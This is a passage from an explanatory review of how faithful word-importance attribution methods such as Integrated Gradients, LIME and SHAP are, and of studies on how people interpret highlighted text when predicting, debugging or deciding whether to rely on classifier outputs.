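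They compared their score with Input X Gradient, GradientShap, LIME, occlusion and ReAGent, a method that replaces tokens with alternatives from a RoBERTa model. They ran the other methods through Inseq, a library built on Captum's methods. Across six small models and four metrics, their score was usually better than the others or close to them. The comparison used only seven prompts, and the deletion test replaced tokens instead of removing them, which probably favours a score based on replacements.

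### Where the rankings disagree

These comparisons, together with the experiments in *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, don't agree on how Captum's methods rank.

| Study | Model and test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Layer-wise Target Propagation* | Llama 8B, IMDB, zeroed embeddings | Integrated Gradients 11.12, Input X Gradient 1.69, random 1.49 |
| Huang and Chan | Llama 8B, IMDB, deletion | Input X Gradient 0.193, random 0.177, Integrated Gradients 0.169 |
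| Pramanik and colleagues | GPT-J, distracting sentences, Soft-NC | Integrated Gradients 1.87, ReAGent 1.68 |
| Pramanik and colleagues | Llama 70B, distracting sentences, Soft-NC | ReAGent 1.55, Integrated Gradients 0.13 |

Higher is better in every row. The first two studies used the same model and the same kind of reviews but ranked Integrated Gradients and Input X Gradient in opposite orders. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* removed tokens only from the review, not the instructions, and combined the effects of removing and keeping the top tokens on the probability of the correct answer. Huang and Chan's deletion test counted changed labels. Either difference could matter. For example, damaging an instruction can change the answer without changing how the model processes the review.

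Pramanik and colleagues describe ReAGent as consistently second to HETA, but in their results for GPT-J, Integrated Gradients has a better Soft-NC score than ReAGent on all three benchmark datasets. Huang and Chan also found that ReAGent did worse than Integrated Gradients on corrected sufficiency, though they limited ReAGent's search to save computation.

### Asking a language model for the scores

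Zhou, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Transformer-Based Classifications of Medical Text Using a Large Language Model*, used the generative model GPT-4o to explain a BERT-type classifier that labelled medical studies as methodologically rigorous or not. They prompted GPT-4o to score the importance of every token in 200 texts. They first gave it the changes in the classifier's output when each token was masked on its own. In each of ten further rounds, GPT-4o chose 10 to 30 combinations of tokens to mask. It then output its scores in batches of 20.

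The researchers tested faithfulness by masking tokens in order of their scores and averaging the change in probability, handling positive and negative tokens separately. Integrated Gradients, run through Captum, scored 0.225, and a version of SHAP scored 0.222. GPT-4o scored 0.025 when it saw only token positions and 0.029 when it also saw the tokens. Masking the tokens GPT-4o had marked as negative should have raised the probability of "rigorous", but tended to lower it. GPT-4o also treated "pilot" as evidence of rigour, contrary to the other two methods and to the criteria human reviewers use. Each explanation cost about a dollar.

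The Integrated Gradients result also has a weakness. Its padding baseline gave "rigorous" a probability of only 11.7%, which may exaggerate the importance of words that favour rigour.

GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so a newer one might do much better. Still, a lack of information can't explain its failure. After the first round, GPT-4o had the numbers for how masking each token individually changed the output, which is what Feature Ablation computes. Copying those numbers with the right sign would have given a complete ablation map without the ten rounds that followed.

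## People reading highlighted text: what they infer and whether it helps

Even a faithful map can leave its reader with a wrong belief about the model, because the reader still has to judge from the shading how much each word mattered. Schuff, Jacovi and colleagues (2022) studied this step separately in *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*. They showed 50 crowdworkers 150 short English review sentences with the words shaded in red, as if by a sentiment classifier. Participants rated how important one word in each sentence had been to the model, on a scale from 1 to 7.

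Schuff and colleagues tested whether words with the same shade got the same rating. The shades were random, so the ratings couldn't be checked against a real model. They fitted a statistical model that predicts the rating from the shade and from features that shouldn't matter, while accounting for differences between participants and between sentences. They then repeated the study twice, once with 25 German speakers and a supposed fact-checking model, and once with 60 people who saw Integrated Gradients scores from a real sentiment classifier.

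Shade had by far the strongest effect, so people read the maps roughly as intended. The table shows what else shifted the ratings.

| Feature | Effect at the same shade, first study | German study | Integrated Gradients study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word length | rises up to about eight letters, then falls | significant | significant |
| Sentence length | lower in longer sentences | significant | not significant |
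| Order in the experiment | higher for later sentences | significant | not significant |
| Sentiment of the word | higher for strongly positive or negative words | not tested | not significant |
| Rank of the shade within the sentence | higher for the darkest words | not significant | significant |

Only word length mattered in all three studies, probably because a long word gets a larger block of colour. Some of the other shifts may be reasonable, because Captum's tutorials normalise the scores within each text, so a reader is right to compare a word with its neighbours. But normalisation already makes words in long texts look paler, and the first two studies suggest that readers rate their importance even lower.

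The participants' comments are more worrying. One participant gave a full stop a 3, although it was red, because they saw no reason for a full stop to be important. A faithful map is most informative when it highlights something odd, like the comma in Captum's BERT tutorial, but this reader relied on their own opinion instead of the map. Readers doing this could also explain the effect of sentiment in the first study, though that effect didn't reappear with Integrated Gradients.

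Schuff and colleagues tried two remedies in the Integrated Gradients study. The first used the statistical model to predict which words people would overrate or underrate, then lightened or darkened those words step by step. For "Great people!" this removed 95% of the *predicted* bias. With real readers, the corrected colours flattened the effect of word order but replaced the word-length bias with a different one just as strong. Even the success with order is modest, because order had no significant effect under the ordinary colours in that study.

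The second remedy, a bar chart that gives every word the same drawing area, removed the effect of word length. Most of the other biases remained under both remedies.

### Neighbouring words

If a map gives separate scores to "New" and "York", the shade of "New" may change how important "York" looks. *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023) tested this on 150 Wikipedia sentences, showing random shades to 64 participants and shades based on SHAP values to another 36.

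When the shades were random, readers rated a moderately shaded word higher if the word to its left was darker and part of the same phrase. They rated it lower if a darker neighbour was outside the phrase. When the shades showed SHAP values, the effects within phrases came from the neighbour on the right instead, and raised or lowered the rating depending on the word's own shade. Jacovi and colleagues suspect this is because the SHAP values of neighbouring words depend on one another.

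The evidence for neighbour effects is weaker than for word length. In the random-shade experiment, the four effects had p-values of 0.002, 0.038, 0.049 and 0.578. After a standard correction for four tests, only the first, the effect of an unrelated word on the left, would count as significant. Jacovi and colleagues call the study a proof of existence for one setting, but they reproduced the effects of word length and order with both kinds of scores.

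### Predicting the model's output

Whether these biases do harm depends on what the reader uses the map for. A reader who wants to predict the model's output on new texts has to learn rules that carry over to them. A reader looking for a defect may only need to notice one strange word. A reader deciding whether to rely on a prediction has to accept the correct ones and reject the wrong ones. A map could easily help with one of these tasks and not the others.

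One standard for judging explanations is simulatability, or how much they help someone predict a model's outputs. In *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024), 36 people with a background in computer science predicted whether a detector would label each document in a set as written by a human or a machine. They then studied explanations for other documents and predicted the labels for the original set again.

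| Method | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | "I understand why" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |
| Anchor (if-then rules) | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |

LIME was the only method with a statistically significant fall, yet participants rated it the most useful of the three. Its maps varied a lot between runs, and on mixed documents its top word came from the right kind of text no more often than a random word would. LIME may have looked clearer because it showed only ten words, while SHAP scored every word. The study had no group that repeated the task without explanations, so the comparison between methods is more reliable than the size of each change.

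Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, gave participants much more opportunity to learn. Their 173 crowdworkers worked with classifiers that separate genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, a task on which people do little better than chance. For each review, participants first guessed the classifier's output. They then had three minutes to edit the text to lower the classifier's confidence without changing the opinion of the hotel, and saw the new confidence after each edit. In the 20 practice reviews, highlights appeared after the guess and updated with every edit. The 10 test reviews had no highlights.

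For BERT, one group saw no highlights, one saw LIME highlights, and one saw Integrated Gradients highlights. The remaining two saw the weights of a linear classifier, a simpler model that adds up one weight per word. Arora and colleagues had trained it to imitate BERT's predictions on about 13,700 other hotel reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88% of them. One of these two groups also got a list of the 20 strongest words for each class.

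| Shown in practice | Outputs guessed correctly | Test reviews flipped to the other class | Average fall in confidence, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.1% | 12.4% | 9.2 points |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% | 6.1 points |
| Integrated Gradients | 56.6% | 13.6% | 10.4 points |
| Linear model's weights | 60.5% | 21.3% | 14.9 points |
| Linear model's weights and word list | 55.7% | 31.6% | 23.6 points |

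None of the explanations significantly improved the guesses. In the editing test, people who had seen BERT's attributions did no better than the control group, while those with the word list flipped two and a half times as many reviews. The gain from the linear weights without the list is less certain because it was not significant at the 5% level.

Integrated Gradients did help while it was on the screen. During practice, that group flipped 23.6% of the reviews, compared with 15.0% for the control group. People could use the map to find words worth changing in that review, but they learned little from it about the next one. LIME didn't help even during practice, although people followed it closely. Of the first words they replaced, 67% were among the 20% of words that LIME highlighted most.

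A list of 40 words applies to every review and can suggest words to add, which a map of one review can't do. About 18% of the insertions in the test contained a word from the list. No group received a list compiled from BERT's own attributions over many reviews, so the experiment doesn't show whether the list had to come from a simpler model. A developer can make such a list with Captum by averaging each word's scores across reviews, and could test it in the same way.

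Human studies are slow, so some researchers now use language models instead of people to make the predictions. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these simulators can make predictions without using the explanations, so a good score may show only that the simulator could do the task itself.

### Finding a defect

The best-known success of word-importance maps was exposing a classifier flaw that accuracy alone would never have revealed. *A Data-Centric Approach to Detecting and Mitigating Demographic Bias* (2025) recounts how the inventors of LIME explained a classifier that separated texts on atheism from texts on Christianity with 94% accuracy. The maps highlighted "posting", "host" and "re", which have nothing to do with religion but were frequent in the training data.

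The example shows that a map can expose a defect, but not how often readers would notice one. Those three words are conspicuous because they obviously have nothing to do with atheism. A shortcut that looks reasonable, such as an actor's name in a film review, is easier to miss, which fits the poor results Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues had with planted cues. The reader who marked down the red full stop might also have dismissed a real defect.

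A convincing test on text would give people several classifiers, some with a planted shortcut and some without, and count both the shortcuts they found and their false alarms. Neither Schoenegger and colleagues nor Arora and colleagues measured these, but Arora and colleagues' editing screen would suit the task well. In their example, the highlights suggest that the classifier associates "My" and "family" with fake reviews. A reader can test this without relying on the map by changing "My family and I" to "We" and seeing at once whether the confidence falls.

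### Deciding whether to rely on a prediction

People who use a classifier's output, such as moderators or teachers, mostly want to know whether to accept it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) defines appropriate reliance as following the AI's advice when it is good and not following it when it is bad. An explanation that makes people trust every prediction more fails this standard, even if people like the explanation.

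Recent experiments on this question mostly use highlights that a language model chose itself, rather than attributions. They can show how coloured text affects people's decisions, but not how much a Captum map would help.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, asked 95 people, about half of them trained tutors, to judge whether a tutor had praised a student effectively. GPT-4 supplied a label that was correct 80% of the time and, in some rounds, highlighted the parts of the text that met the guidelines. Highlights had no significant effect on accuracy or on how often people followed a wrong label. Tutors were right 70.3% of the time with the label alone and 70.7% with highlights added. Both groups would have been right more often if they had always accepted the label. With highlights, tutors' average time per item rose from 5.9 to 11.1 seconds, and the other participants slowed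 down by a similar amount.

*HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) found a benefit from highlighting. Language models answered arithmetic and reading questions and marked which facts in the question each part of the answer used. Then 63 students judged ten answers each, with at most two minutes per answer. Some students saw the highlights, and the others saw the same answers without them.

| | With highlights | Without highlights |
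|---|---|---|
| Average time per answer | 47 seconds | 62 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted | 84.5% | 78.8% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 54.8% | 72.2% |

With highlights, students were faster and accepted more of the correct answers, but they also accepted 45% of the wrong ones, up from 28%. They seem to have become more willing to accept any answer rather than better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Nguyen and colleagues argue that highlights still help overall because language models are usually right. By their figures, this holds if the model is right more than about 75% of the time. At 90%, highlights would raise the students' overall accuracy by 3.4 points, but 5.6% of the answers they accept would be wrong, up from 3.8%.

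The benefit is also less certain than the harm. If the published spreads measure variation between students and the two groups were about the same size, the gain on correct answers is smaller than its standard error, while the loss on wrong answers is about 2.6 times its standard error.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), written explanations did not meaningfully improve average accuracy, and reliance on wrong predictions rose at least as much as reliance on correct ones. The paper also cites a meta-analysis in which feature-based explanations often did not help people make better decisions than they made with the prediction alone.

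Speed can be a worthwhile goal in itself for people with many decisions to make. Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) found in *Explainability and Hate Speech* that structured explanations cut professional social media moderators' decision time by 7.4%. Generic explanations made no difference, and the moderators often ignored them.

Users in one study preferred written reasons to highlighted words. In *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, Naveed, Shajalal and colleagues (2026) had 166 people compare two explanations of why a product review had been marked as fake or genuine. One highlighted words using layer-wise relevance propagation, and the other was a short list of reasons written by a language model. On a scale from −2 to 2, where positive numbers favour the written reasons, the average was 1.33 for satisfaction and 1.22 for trust.

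These ratings are weak evidence of whether participants relied on the classifier appropriately, because the study didn't test whether they could spot a wrong classification. The language model wrote the reasons without using the classifier's scores. It made its own classification of the review as fake or genuine, then justified it with cues that people had named in interviews, such as excessive detail. Naveed and colleagues then used a second prompt to request a "convincing, trustworthy explanation". They acknowledge that they didn't assess faithfulness.

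Participants noticed that highlighting a word doesn't explain why it matters. One asked for a short note beside each highlight. A developer could base this note on a deletion test, for example by stating how far the probability falls when the word is removed, and a reader could check it against the model.
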